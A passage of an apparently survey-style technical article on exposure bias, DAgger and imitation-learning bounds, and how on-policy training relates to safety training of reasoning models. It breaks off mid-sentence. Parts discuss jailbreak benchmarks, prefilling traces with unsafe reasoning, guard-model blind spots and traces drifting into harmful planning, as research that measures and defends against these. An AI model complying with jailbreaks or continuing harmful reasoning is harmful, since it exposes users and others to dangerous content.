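# Exposure bias and on-policy training in the safety of self-generated reasoning

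## Exposure bias and the safety training of reasoning models

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a language model to predict the next word of text that someone else wrote and then using it to continue text that it has written itself, including its mistakes. Researchers named the problem in 2015, in work on translation, summarisation and image captioning, where a typical output was a single sentence. The term has since returned in research on the safety of reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. If safety training uses only careful text by another author, it may never cover the situations that a model's own working leads to.

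### Given prefixes and self-written prefixes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes the prompt $x$ and the output so far, $y_{<t}$, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw, appends it and repeats the step. The output so far is the prefix, and prompt and prefix together make up the state. The log probability of a whole output is a sum over steps, which Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write as

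$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Ordinary training maximises this sum over a set of example outputs, and the prefix in each term comes from the example. If the model favours a wrong token at step five, the loss goes up, but step six still starts from the five correct tokens. This procedure is called teacher forcing. *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes the network as taking the ground truth as input at each time step. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls the result a "comfort zone", since an error in training never affects the next input.

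During generation there is no true previous token to fall back on. Bengio and colleagues worried that one wrong choice could put the model in a region of states very different from those in the training data, where it would then choose badly again. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called the discrepancy exposure bias: in training the model meets words drawn from the data distribution and never words drawn from its own. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of his course on post-training, sets the two situations side by side as expectations. With $\pi_T$ for the source of the training text (the teacher) and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training (the student), they are

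$$\text{training: } \; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi_T} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, u_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, u_{<t})\big), \qquad \text{use: } \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\, \ell(x, a).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\ell$ is whichever loss matters when the model is used. The exposure bias comes from the distributions in the subscripts. A prefix that never occurs in the teacher's text has no weight in the training loss, however often the student writes it.

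The formula implies that exposure bias requires an imperfect fit, because a student that matched the teacher perfectly would also produce the teacher's prefixes, and the mismatch would vanish. Training can still affect what the model does after a prefix that has no weight in the loss, because the same parameters compute the next token everywhere. A model may well carry a lesson over to states that its training data lack. The definition therefore establishes that a mismatch exists, but experiments are needed to determine how much damage it does.

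The two groups proposed different remedies in 2015. In Bengio and colleagues' scheduled sampling, the next input at each training step is the true token with probability $\epsilon$ and the model's own prediction otherwise. The value of $\epsilon$ starts high, because a barely trained model would feed itself noise, and falls as training goes on. Scores rose in captioning and parsing, although the target at each step was still the example's next word, whatever the model had just written. Ranzato and colleagues also objected that the ordinary training loss grades single words while evaluation grades the whole output. Their algorithm, MIXER, starts from a conventionally trained model, gradually lets it continue from its own words, and scores the finished sentence by its overlap with a reference text. This changes both the source of the prefixes and the form of the training signal, so a gain could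 come from either, as is also true in much of the later safety work.

Current papers mostly use the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" training. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state; for a language model, the action is the next token. On-policy training uses text sampled from the current model, and off-policy training uses any other text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, apply this distinction strictly. They count text from an earlier version of the same model as off-policy, even if it was on-policy when developers collected it. If a teacher grades that text again, the labels are new but the text is still off-policy. Likewise, a prefix that the teacher wrote remains off-policy when the student adds a new token to it. They reserve "offline" for learning from a fixed collection,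 which is a separate distinction.

### Reasoning models and their safety training

A reasoning model writes out its working, the reasoning trace, before its final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the leading examples and finds no obvious structural difference between such models and ordinary chat models. They differ in their training. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), developers either build up the reasoning by reinforcement learning or distil it from a large reasoning model into a smaller one. In the notation of *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model first samples a trace $z = (z_1, \dots, z_L)$ given the prompt $x$, and then samples the answer $y$ given both $x$ and $z$, so the whole trace is part of the state from which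 the answer starts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is teacher forcing on a chosen set of outputs. For safety, these are typically traces in which a model recognises a harmful request and refuses it, mixed with helpful replies to harmless requests. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the outputs itself, a program scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. An outcome reward gives the finished output a single score, while a process reward scores the steps within it. Zhang and colleagues use an outcome reward of 1 for a safe answer to a harmful prompt or a safe, non-refusing answer to a harmless one, and 0 for everything else.

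Guard models are classifiers that label a prompt, trace or answer as safe or unsafe, and safety researchers use them for three jobs. The first is filtering training data, as Llama-Guard-3-8B does in *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). The second is locating the point at which a trace turns unsafe. Zhang and colleagues do this with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which gives a label after every token, and they call a trace unsafe only after two unsafe labels in a row, to reduce the effect of noise. The third is judging outputs at test time. Some studies use one guard for two of these jobs. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-Guard filters the training data of one of the competing methods and also decides which test responses count as harmful. A blind spot in the guard would then affect both the training and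 the score, so the score would not reveal it.

### The diagnosis and its four parts

The thesis is that short safety demonstrations from another source leave a model untrained on the states it reaches in its own long reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues come closest to stating it in full. They argue that early safety training fine-tunes a model on benign traces only, so the model does not learn to recover when an attack brings it into an unsafe state, such as a trace that already includes a decision to explain how to make a drug. In their view, adding corrections by an expert model has limited benefit because fixed examples differ from the errors that the model actually makes. *PolicyAlign* (2026), a method for training models to follow a written safety policy, cites exposure bias as its reason for training on the student model's own samples, and Fu and colleagues also use the term.

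That sentence contains four claims, which need not stand or fall together: they concern who wrote the text, how long it is, whether unsafe states occur in it, and how dense the training signal is. Song and Zheng's general objective for distillation helps to keep them apart:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu}\big[\, w(s)\, D_f\big(q(\cdot \mid s^T) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

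The distribution $d_\mu$ determines the states in which the student receives supervision, and $w$ sets how much each state counts. The target $q$ is what the teacher would do in that state, possibly with extra information in its view $s^T$, and $D_f$ measures how much the student disagrees with $q$. Authorship, length and the presence of unsafe states are properties of $d_\mu$. Density is how much of $q$ the student receives.

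Authorship comes in degrees. SafeChain, a widely used safety data set, contains traces by a 70-billion-parameter model. For ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues take a frozen copy of the student, tell it that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, keep the responses that the guard accepts, and fine-tune the student on them. The student is the author here, yet the training is off-policy, since the copy never changes and works under an instruction that the deployed model will not have. Lee and colleagues also show how to put a number on foreign authorship. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the guard accepts one of the student's own responses to a given prompt, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the student's original distribution, and $p^{+}_{\text{ref}}$ the same distribution restricted to accepted responses. Any distribution $r$ over accepted responses then satisfies

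$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+}_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the distance that unavoidably comes from keeping only safe responses, about 0.69 if the guard accepts half of them. The second is the extra distance between the training data and the student's own distribution of safe responses, and it is zero only if the two match. Neither term depends on the teacher's size, so data from a teacher no larger than the student can still differ from what the student would write. The refusal instruction can also add to the second term, because it may change which safe responses are likely. Lee and colleagues caution that this distance does not by itself determine how well the trained model performs.

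The argument that exposure bias worsens with length is partly arithmetic. Suppose each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the model outside the region that training covered, and that the model never returns. A 100-token answer would then leave that region about 10% of the time, and a 5,000-token trace more than 99% of the time. Both assumptions may fail for a model that can notice and correct an error halfway through. Some evidence also suggests that the start of a response matters more than its length. Fu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with those of a safety-prompted teacher on 500 harmful examples. The two differed most within the first ten tokens of the response, and the gap shrank after about the thirtieth. If the decision to comply generally comes that early, short demonstrations could cover it.

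Existing methods vary independently in who wrote the training text and whether it contains unsafe states. ThinkSafe trains on self-written text with hardly any unsafe states, because a guard filters out most unsafe reasoning. RECAP, the method of *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), starts the trace with unsafe reasoning from other models (prefilling) and applies reinforcement learning to what the student writes next. Self-ReSET uses unsafe states that the student wrote itself. Zhang and colleagues cut the student's traces where they turn unsafe and restart training from those points. Plain reinforcement learning also reaches self-written unsafe states, but only while the model still produces them, and successful safety training makes them rarer.

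The last factor, density, is how much training signal each output provides. SFT supplies one correct token per position. An outcome reward supplies a single number for a trace of perhaps thousands of tokens. In DAPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in Self-ReSET, the model writes a group of outputs per prompt, and the group provides no signal if all its rewards are the same, as when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. On-policy distillation has the densest signal because the student writes the output and a teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. Fu and colleagues use a frozen copy of the student as the teacher and give it an extra safety instruction. The idea of correcting a learner in the states it reaches itself goes back to DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm.

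Comparing SFT with reinforcement learning thus changes both who writes the training text and how dense the training signal is, and usually one change is expected to help while the other is expected to hurt. Fu and colleagues control more than most, using the same prompts and fine-tuning protocol for ThinkSafe and their own method. But ThinkSafe trains on single tokens from fixed text, while their method trains on full probability distributions over newly generated text, so we can't tell from the difference in outcome how much each change contributed.

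### What the safety tests measure

Most of these studies use the same four sets of prompts. HarmBench and StrongReject test how models respond to direct harmful requests. The adversarial part of WildJailbreak contains harmful requests written as jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's safety training. XSTest checks for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It is needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the other three.

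Papers differ in whether a lower or a higher score is better. Lee and colleagues and Fu and colleagues report the share of harmful responses, which is close to what other papers call the attack success rate, and the share of refusals on XSTest. Lower is better for both. Zhang and colleagues report the defence success rate and the share of harmless requests with which the model complies, where higher is better. Their defence success rate of 63.3% for the original Qwen3-8B on HarmBench corresponds to a harmful response rate of 36.7%. Even after this conversion, the results are not directly comparable, because Fu and colleagues take one response per prompt, always choosing the most probable token, whereas Zhang and colleagues average over four attempts. The judge may differ as well.

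Lee and colleagues' safety average can mislead because it gives equal weight to the three harmfulness rates and the over-refusal rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, training on refusals without any reasoning gets a slightly better average than no safety training (43.89 against 48.22, where lower is better), even though the trained model refuses 83.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The phrase "out of distribution" can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues use it for their jailbreak tests, including WildJailbreak, but their training prompts also come partly from WildJailbreak. They trained on direct requests and tested on adversarial ones, so the WildJailbreak test differs from training in the form of the attack but not in the source of the prompts.

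A score for the final answer carries no information about the trace, so Zhang and colleagues compute a recovery rate, the share of traces flagged as unsafe by the guard that still end in a safe answer. This is the most direct measure of the thesis's subject, but it has two weaknesses. First, the guard that flags the traces also selected the unsafe prefixes for training. Second, each model is scored on its own set of flagged traces, so a model with few flagged traces is scored on a small set of cases that may be harder than those of a model with many.

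## What imitation-learning theory says about compounding errors

Researchers in imitation learning analysed the mismatch between the states a learner is given in training and the states it produces itself five years before the term "exposure bias" appeared. An imitation learner studies what an expert did in each state, such as how a driver steered at each bend, and then acts alone, so its own actions determine which states it meets. Text generation is a simple case because the next state is always the current state plus one token. The theory shows how quickly errors can add up over a long output and when consulting the expert during training helps.

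### How errors can grow with the square of the length

Behaviour cloning trains the learner by supervised learning on the states that the expert visited, so SFT on demonstrations is behaviour cloning for language models. Take a task of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. For safety, let an unsafe step cost 1 and a safe step 0. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ for the expert. The error rate $e$ is the average probability, over the $T$ steps, that the learner departs from the expert's action in a state that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

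$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e.$$

One way to derive the $T^2e$ bound is to follow the learner up to its first departure from the expert. Until then it is in states that the expert also visits, where its error rate averages $e$. The chance of at least one departure in $T$ steps is therefore at most $Te$, the sum of the chances at each step. After a departure, the learner may be in a state that the training data never covered, and nothing limits what it does there. At worst, every step incurs a loss of 1, for a total of $T$. Multiplying the chance $Te$ by the loss $T$ gives $T^2e$. The bound grows with the square of the length because a longer output has more steps at which the learner can depart from the expert and more steps afterwards that can incur loss.

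Suppose that $T = 100$, that the learner errs with probability 0.001 at every step, and that an error makes all later steps unsafe. The expected number of unsafe steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1 - 0.999^t\big) = 100 - 999\,\big(1 - 0.999^{100}\big) \approx 4.9.$$

If each step has a 0.1% chance of introducing a permanent error, about 9.5% of 100-step traces go wrong, and those average 51 unsafe steps. The expected number of unsafe steps per trace is therefore 4.9, compared with 0.1 if each error lasted only one step. For 1,000-step traces with permanent errors, the expected number rises to about 368, which is 75 times as many for ten times the length. The increase is less than a hundredfold only because a trace cannot have more unsafe steps than total steps.

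The bound gives 10 for the 100-step case, about twice the exact figure, because it allows for errors at the worst possible moment. A learner that errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never again also has an average error rate of 0.001, but it loses all 100 steps whenever it errs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports an example with exactly the loss this learner would have, so the bound is tight. This matters for safety if the first few tokens are decisive, as Fu and colleagues' measurements suggest, because errors there do the most damage.

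Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen (2006). His formula for the expected number of mistakes describes a process in which each error flips the output between right and wrong, so a second error repairs the first. With the same numbers, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes, only slightly fewer than 4.9. Because these accidental repairs are as rare as errors themselves, they do little to slow the growth in mistakes.

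The quadratic bound assumes that every unsafe step counts. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general bound, $RTe$, where $R$ is the most that a whole trajectory can gain or lose. If every step counts, $R = T$ and the bound is $T^2e$. Most of the safety tests described above score only the final answer, so $R = 1$ and the worst case for behaviour cloning is $Te$, which grows linearly with $T$ and gives 10% unsafe answers in the example. The quadratic bound applies when unsafe content in the trace is itself harmful, for instance because users can read it.

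### DAgger and the cost of one mistake

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. In its usual form it works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm stores every state visited together with the expert's action.
2. A supervised learner trains on all the pairs stored so far.
3. The new learner performs the task itself. Optionally, the expert takes over some of the actions, with a share that shrinks towards zero over the rounds.
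4. For every state reached in this way, the expert gives the action that it would take there, and the algorithm adds the new pairs to the old ones.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for $N$ rounds, after which the developer keeps the learner that does best on validation data.

The important difference from behaviour cloning is step 4, in which the expert gives the action it would take in states the learner reached through its own mistakes. Scheduled sampling instead keeps the original example's next word as the target.

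The guarantee depends on how much a single mistake costs if the expert then takes over. Let $u$ be the largest such cost, over all states that the learner reaches and all actions it could take there. Let $e$ now stand for the learner's error rate in its own states. Ross and colleagues show that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTe.$$

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time, using policies in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Going from $t-1$ to $t$ changes who acts at a single step. If the learner makes an error at that step, the expected cost rises by at most $u$; otherwise it stays the same. Summing over all $T$ changes bounds the difference between the learner's cost and the expert's by $uTe$. For $T = 100$ and $e = 0.001$, the bound is 0.1 if the expert can undo a mistake in one step, 0.5 if it needs five, and 10 if it cannot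 undo it at all. In the last case $u$ equals $T$, so the bound is again $T^2e$ and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of behaviour cloning.

Recoverability means that $u$ is small. It is a property of the task and the expert, so a learner can fail to recover where the expert would have done so easily. Behaviour cloning does not teach recovery if the expert never needed to recover in its demonstrations. The cloned policy may have a tiny error rate in the expert's states but a large one in the states it reaches itself, and the linear bound uses only the latter. DAgger addresses this by training on the states the learner reaches.

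Whether a safety failure is recoverable depends on what counts as harm. A trace that has drifted into planning a harmful answer can still end in a refusal, and if only the answer matters, the drift may do almost no harm. Once the answer contains usable instructions for a weapon, a later apology doesn't undo the harm, so $u$ is as large as that harm. The same lapse can therefore be recoverable if the trace is hidden but not if it is visible.

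DAgger's own guarantee has further conditions. After a number of rounds of order $uT$, up to logarithmic factors, at least one of the learned policies has a cost of at most $J(\pi^*) + uTe_N$ plus a constant. Here $e_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight over the states collected in all rounds. If no policy that the learner can represent imitates the expert well in those states, $e_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes unlimited samples in each round and a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem explains why DAgger should work but does not guarantee that it will work for a language model.

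### An illustration with two states

A simple chain shows how much recovery can matter. The rates in it are invented. A trace is either safe or unsafe. At each step a safe trace turns unsafe with probability $p$, and an unsafe trace turns safe again with probability $r$. If it starts safe, the probability that it is unsafe after $t$ steps is

$$P_t = \frac{p}{p+r}\Big(1 - (1-p-r)^t\Big).$$

With $p = 0.01$ and no recovery, 63% of traces are unsafe after 100 steps and more than 99.9% after 1,000. With a recovery rate of $r = 0.2$, about 5% are unsafe after 100 steps, and that share stays the same in longer traces. To reach 5% at step 100 without recovery, training would have to cut the rate of new errors about twentyfold, to 0.05% per step.

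Recovery shortens the time traces remain unsafe, but 63% of them still turn unsafe at some point in the first 100 steps. A developer who worries about the content of the trace would therefore still have to reduce $p$, while one who worries only about the answer could concentrate on raising $r$. The chain also assumes that recovery is equally likely at every unsafe step. A model may be less likely to turn back after writing a page of harmful planning than after writing a sentence, in which case long traces would do worse than the formula implies. Recovery rates measured in the experiments that restart training in unsafe traces are a better guide than the invented 20%.

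### When the length of the task drops out

Foster and colleagues challenge the conclusion that behaviour cloning must suffer on long tasks. Their main result concerns an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. If the learner trains on $n$ complete expert trajectories, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

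where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner can choose from. The length $T$ does not appear. For this to amount to independence from length, four conditions have to hold:

- The learner's set of policies contains the expert, a condition called realisability.
- Training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the ordinary loss of SFT.
- The complexity of the set, $\log|\Pi|$, does not grow with $T$. This generally requires the same parameters to serve every step, as they do in a language model.
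- The total reward stays within the range $R$ however long the task is.

The proof uses $\rho$, the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a trajectory, instead of the error rate per step. The learner's expected reward is at most $R\rho$ below the expert's. $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions, because the two trajectories are identical until the first disagreement. The shift from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds nothing to this bound. Training on $n$ whole trajectories reduces $\rho$ to order $\log|\Pi|/n$, whatever their length.

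This is compatible with the quadratic bound because Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues ask how large the error will be after a given number of demonstrations. At a fixed error rate of 0.001 per step, a longer output is still riskier. But longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps, and under Foster and colleagues' conditions the error per step falls fast enough to offset the greater length. Extrapolating from a token error rate measured on short answers to a 5,000-token trace relies on Ross and Bagnell's result. Foster and colleagues' result would apply only if the demonstrations were full-length traces, so it doesn't cover short safety demonstrations.

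Language models usually sample their tokens, so an expert with random behaviour is the more relevant case. The shortfall then shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$ and is proportional to a measure of how much the expert's results vary. It still doesn't depend on length if $R$ is fixed. If every step counts and $R = T$, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, and Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm avoids this, even one that can consult the expert during training. The growth is only linear in $T$ if no single action changes the expected outcome by much, a condition close to recoverability.

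They also prove that when one set of parameters serves all steps and the expert is realisable, no algorithm that consults the expert interactively improves on behaviour cloning for every set of policies. DAgger keeps its advantage, $uT$ against $T^2$, for learners with separate parameters for each step, but language models share parameters across steps. So the classical length-based argument for on-policy training does not automatically apply to them.

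Safety training meets some of the theorem's conditions, but others may fail. SFT uses the right loss, parameters are shared, and a test of the final answer fixes $R$ at 1. Realisability is doubtful when a small student imitates a much larger teacher, as it does with SafeChain's traces. If the best available policy still has an error rate of $e_0$ per step in the expert's states, a term $RTe_0$, which grows with length, can return for the simplest form of behaviour cloning. The logarithmic loss avoids this only if some available policy is close to the expert over whole trajectories, which is a stronger condition. The theorem also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training. An attacker breaks that assumption by writing a new kind of jailbreak or placing unsafe text at the start of the trace. For a network with billions of parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is vastly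 larger than the size of any safety data set, so the formula describes how errors scale but cannot supply a usable failure rate.

The experiments by Foster and colleagues partly support the theory. They trained imitators with the same architecture as the expert, which ensures realisability, and varied the length of the task. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, the imitator's shortfall hardly changed between 50 and 500 steps, and in Beamrider it fell. In a small driving task it grew slightly. In the only language task, a small GPT-2-style transformer, used as both expert and imitator, had to complete a string of brackets so that each one closed in the right order. The shortfall in this task grew with length. Foster and colleagues suggest that this is because longer bracket strings require a more complex policy, and the size of the expert's weights, their proxy for complexity,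 also rose with length. Reasoning traces probably resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, since each step can depend on anything written earlier.

Foster and colleagues also identify a reason to consult an expert that does not depend on length. They construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but its second action is easy to imitate and repairs any mistake made in the first. DAgger can ignore the first step and learn the repair from a handful of episodes. Behaviour cloning has to imitate the first step well, so it needs more demonstrations as that step becomes more complex. They call the example "somewhat contrived", but safety training may have a similar structure. Imitating a careful teacher's whole way of reasoning is hard, while noticing that a plan has become harmful and stopping may be easier. If so, training on unsafe states could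 help even in fairly short traces.

### Another reason why reinforcement learning may help

If consulting an expert adds so little in theory, the practical success of on-policy methods needs explaining. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for preference training, in which people compare pairs of outputs. An offline method trains the model directly on these comparisons. An online method first trains a reward model to predict them, then uses its scores to train the language model on newly sampled outputs. Sampling from the model cannot add information about what people prefer, and the paper proves that both methods lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward models can express exactly the same preferences as the policies.

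They also doubt that the usual argument for DAgger applies to language models. A learner benefits from seeing its mistakes if it can correct them, but a language model can only append text and cannot delete a bad token. This objection is strong when the model is writing a short summary, but a reasoning model can write that its previous plan was wrong and continue differently. The bad text stays in the state, but the answer need not follow from it. How much the objection matters therefore depends, again, on what the cost function covers, and on whether models actually correct themselves.

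In their experiments, online training nevertheless did better than offline training. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser (DPO) for both methods. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the summaries from the online-trained models, and the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of data. Nearly tripling the online training set by adding prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples merely make optimisation easier.

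They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple judge is easier to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that a simple judge would rate highly. They tested this by removing the difference in difficulty. When summaries had only two words, online training gained about one percentage point at most. When the reward was overlap with a particular reference summary, so that judging required knowing the text to be written, online training gained nothing. Both results fit the explanation, although each test also changed the task in other ways.

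In safety, a rival explanation to exposure bias is that recognising a harmful answer is probably easier than producing a good trace that avoids one. Fairly small guard models can already recognise harmful answers, so reinforcement learning against a guard could beat SFT even if the model had no trouble with its own prefixes. A better score after on-policy training is therefore not enough to show that exposure bias was the problem. The comparison with the summarisation experiments is imperfect, because their reward model learned from the same comparisons as the offline policy. A guard has usually learned from other data, so its scores can add information that the demonstrations lack.

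### Where safety training matches DAgger

DAgger trains the learner on the states it reaches itself, labeled with the action an expert would take in each. The table compares this with the main kinds of safety training.

| Method | States in training | Expert | Label | Cost that training reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Those reached by the learner, including earlier versions of it | Available on request | The expert's action in every state | Disagreement with the expert |
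| SFT on demonstrations | Prefixes of the demonstrations | Author of the demonstrations | The next token in the demonstration | Low probability of the demonstrated tokens |
| Outcome-reward reinforcement learning | Those reached by the current model | None | One score for the finished output | Unsafe answers and needless refusals |
| Restarts from unsafe prefixes | A chosen unsafe prefix, then the current model's continuation | None | One score for the finished output | Unsafe answers after an unsafe start |
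| On-policy distillation | Those reached by the current student | A teacher model | The teacher's probabilities for the next token in every state | Divergence from the teacher |

Reinforcement learning also trains the model on states it reaches itself, but no expert shows it what to write there. The model has to find a safe continuation by chance before the reward can make that continuation more likely. Suppose a model turns back from a particular unsafe state in 1% of attempts, and the algorithm samples eight continuations. At least one will be safe about 8% of the time. In the other 92% of groups, every attempt fails and the group provides no signal, whereas DAgger's expert would supply the right action at the first visit. The linear bound therefore does not carry over to outcome-reward training, even though that training is on-policy.

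Restarts ensure that training includes unsafe states, but training still lacks an expert. RECAP differs from DAgger more than Self-ReSET does, because the student does not generate RECAP's unsafe prefixes. DAgger itself is not fully on-policy by Song and Zheng's strict definition, because each round also trains on states that earlier versions of the learner reached.

On-policy distillation is the closest match, provided that the teacher qualifies as an expert. The constant $u$ measures how much harm a mistake does when the expert takes over from that point. It is small when, for example, a human driver takes over a skidding car and knows how to recover. But a teacher model that takes over in the middle of an unsafe trace may continue it, as language models tend to continue the text they are given, and then $u$ is large and the labels are wrong. Experiments on teacher-guided correction have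 measured how much less reliable teachers become on long student prefixes. A frozen copy of the student with a safety instruction is an easy teacher to set up, but the instruction has to outweigh everything the student has already written.

### A distributional version of DAgger

In 2026 researchers adapted DAgger to reasoning models explicitly. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, start from the observation that a reward for the final answer leaves much available information unused, such as error messages, critiques or a correct solution. Their method, DistIL, is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees this feedback, while the student does not. With $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $q$ for the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ for the student, the objective is to minimise

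$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(-\sum_{a} q(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\Big)\right].$$

The expectation over the student's outputs comes from DAgger. The inner sum is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which replaces DAgger's single correct action with a whole distribution. If the teacher's probabilities are not accessible, training can use samples of its next token instead, so the teacher could also be a human or an external model.

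DistIL differs from earlier self-distillation in two respects. One is the direction in which it compares the student's and teacher's distributions. Some methods minimise the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's choices instead of the teacher's, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can make the student worse even when the teacher is better. In a made-up example, three possible outputs have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student chooses them with probabilities 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 and earns 0.40 on average, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.55, 0.01 and 0.44 and it earns 0.555. The reverse KL divergence penalises the student mainly for choosing the middle output much more often than the teacher does. A small step of natural gradient descent, the idealised update used in the proof, shifts probability away from that output, but about two-thirds of it goes to the worst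 output, so the average reward falls. The same kind of step on the cross-entropy moves all three probabilities straight towards the teacher's, and the reward rises.

The other difference is that DistIL adds a term that lowers the probability of tokens in proportion to the disagreement that follows them. A token can be harmless in itself and still lead to states in which student and teacher disagree badly. Earlier methods miss this because they compute the update at each position as if the prefix were fixed. In a two-step example by Agrawal and colleagues, the fixed-prefix update for an earlier type of objective gets stuck at an expected reward of 1/3, while the full update reaches 2/5. Such a term could matter for a safety failure that begins with an innocent-looking decision to analyse a request, though nobody in this work tested it on safety.

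Recoverability also matters in DistIL's theory. The bound on the student's shortfall relative to the teacher contains a term proportional to $\mu T$, where $\mu$ is the greatest loss from one arbitrary action if the teacher acts from then on, much like $u$ above. Another term grows with the teacher's randomness, and the bound requires the student's and teacher's distributions to overlap sufficiently. The claim that each update improves the student rests on a simpler assumption, that the teacher earns at least as much reward as the student, but this assumption refers to outputs that the teacher writes from the beginning. A safety-instructed copy acting as the teacher can easily meet it by refusing at once, and still be a poor guide in the middle of an unsafe trace that the student wrote.

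The experiments covered science questions, programming and mathematics. The clearest comparison with outcome-reward training used 738 mathematics problems, drawn in part from a set that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all of 512 attempts. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that, like DAPO, compares rewards within a group, did not change the tested models because no attempt succeeded. SFT made them worse on most benchmarks. DistIL, whose teacher could see the correct solutions, had the best results in most comparisons. This is a practical example of the missing expert in the table, since a model that never succeeds by itself gains nothing from visiting its own states unless a teacher tells it what to do there.

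The science results give less support to a simple preference for on-policy data. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO, a self-distillation method based on the reverse KL divergence. In the same training time, GRPO reached 62.7% when it used only fresh outputs and 71.1% when it also learned from reweighted outputs of earlier versions of the model, so the less strictly on-policy variant did better by more than eight points. DistIL's three-point lead over SDPO reflects both of its changes together, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the lead came from the direction of the divergence or from the credit assignment to early tokens.

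## Experiments on exposure bias in text generation

How much exposure bias harms a real language model depends on how often the model errs and whether it recovers. Theory cannot settle either question, so researchers have tried to measure the harm since the term appeared. Early experiments used small models that wrote translations or encyclopaedia text, and they produced opposite results. Recent work on reasoning traces and software agents shows clearer benefits from training a model on states the model itself reaches, provided that a stronger model supplies the next step.

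### Scheduled sampling and its objective

Scheduled sampling, Bengio and colleagues' remedy for exposure bias, can train a model on the wrong target. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the model continues from its own token, but it must still predict the example's next word. If the example is "I took a long walk" and the model samples "went" instead of "took", the next target is still "a", so training makes "I went a long walk" more likely.

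Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this flaw does not disappear with more data. He considered sequences of two symbols, with $P$ for the true distribution and $Q$ for the model's. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

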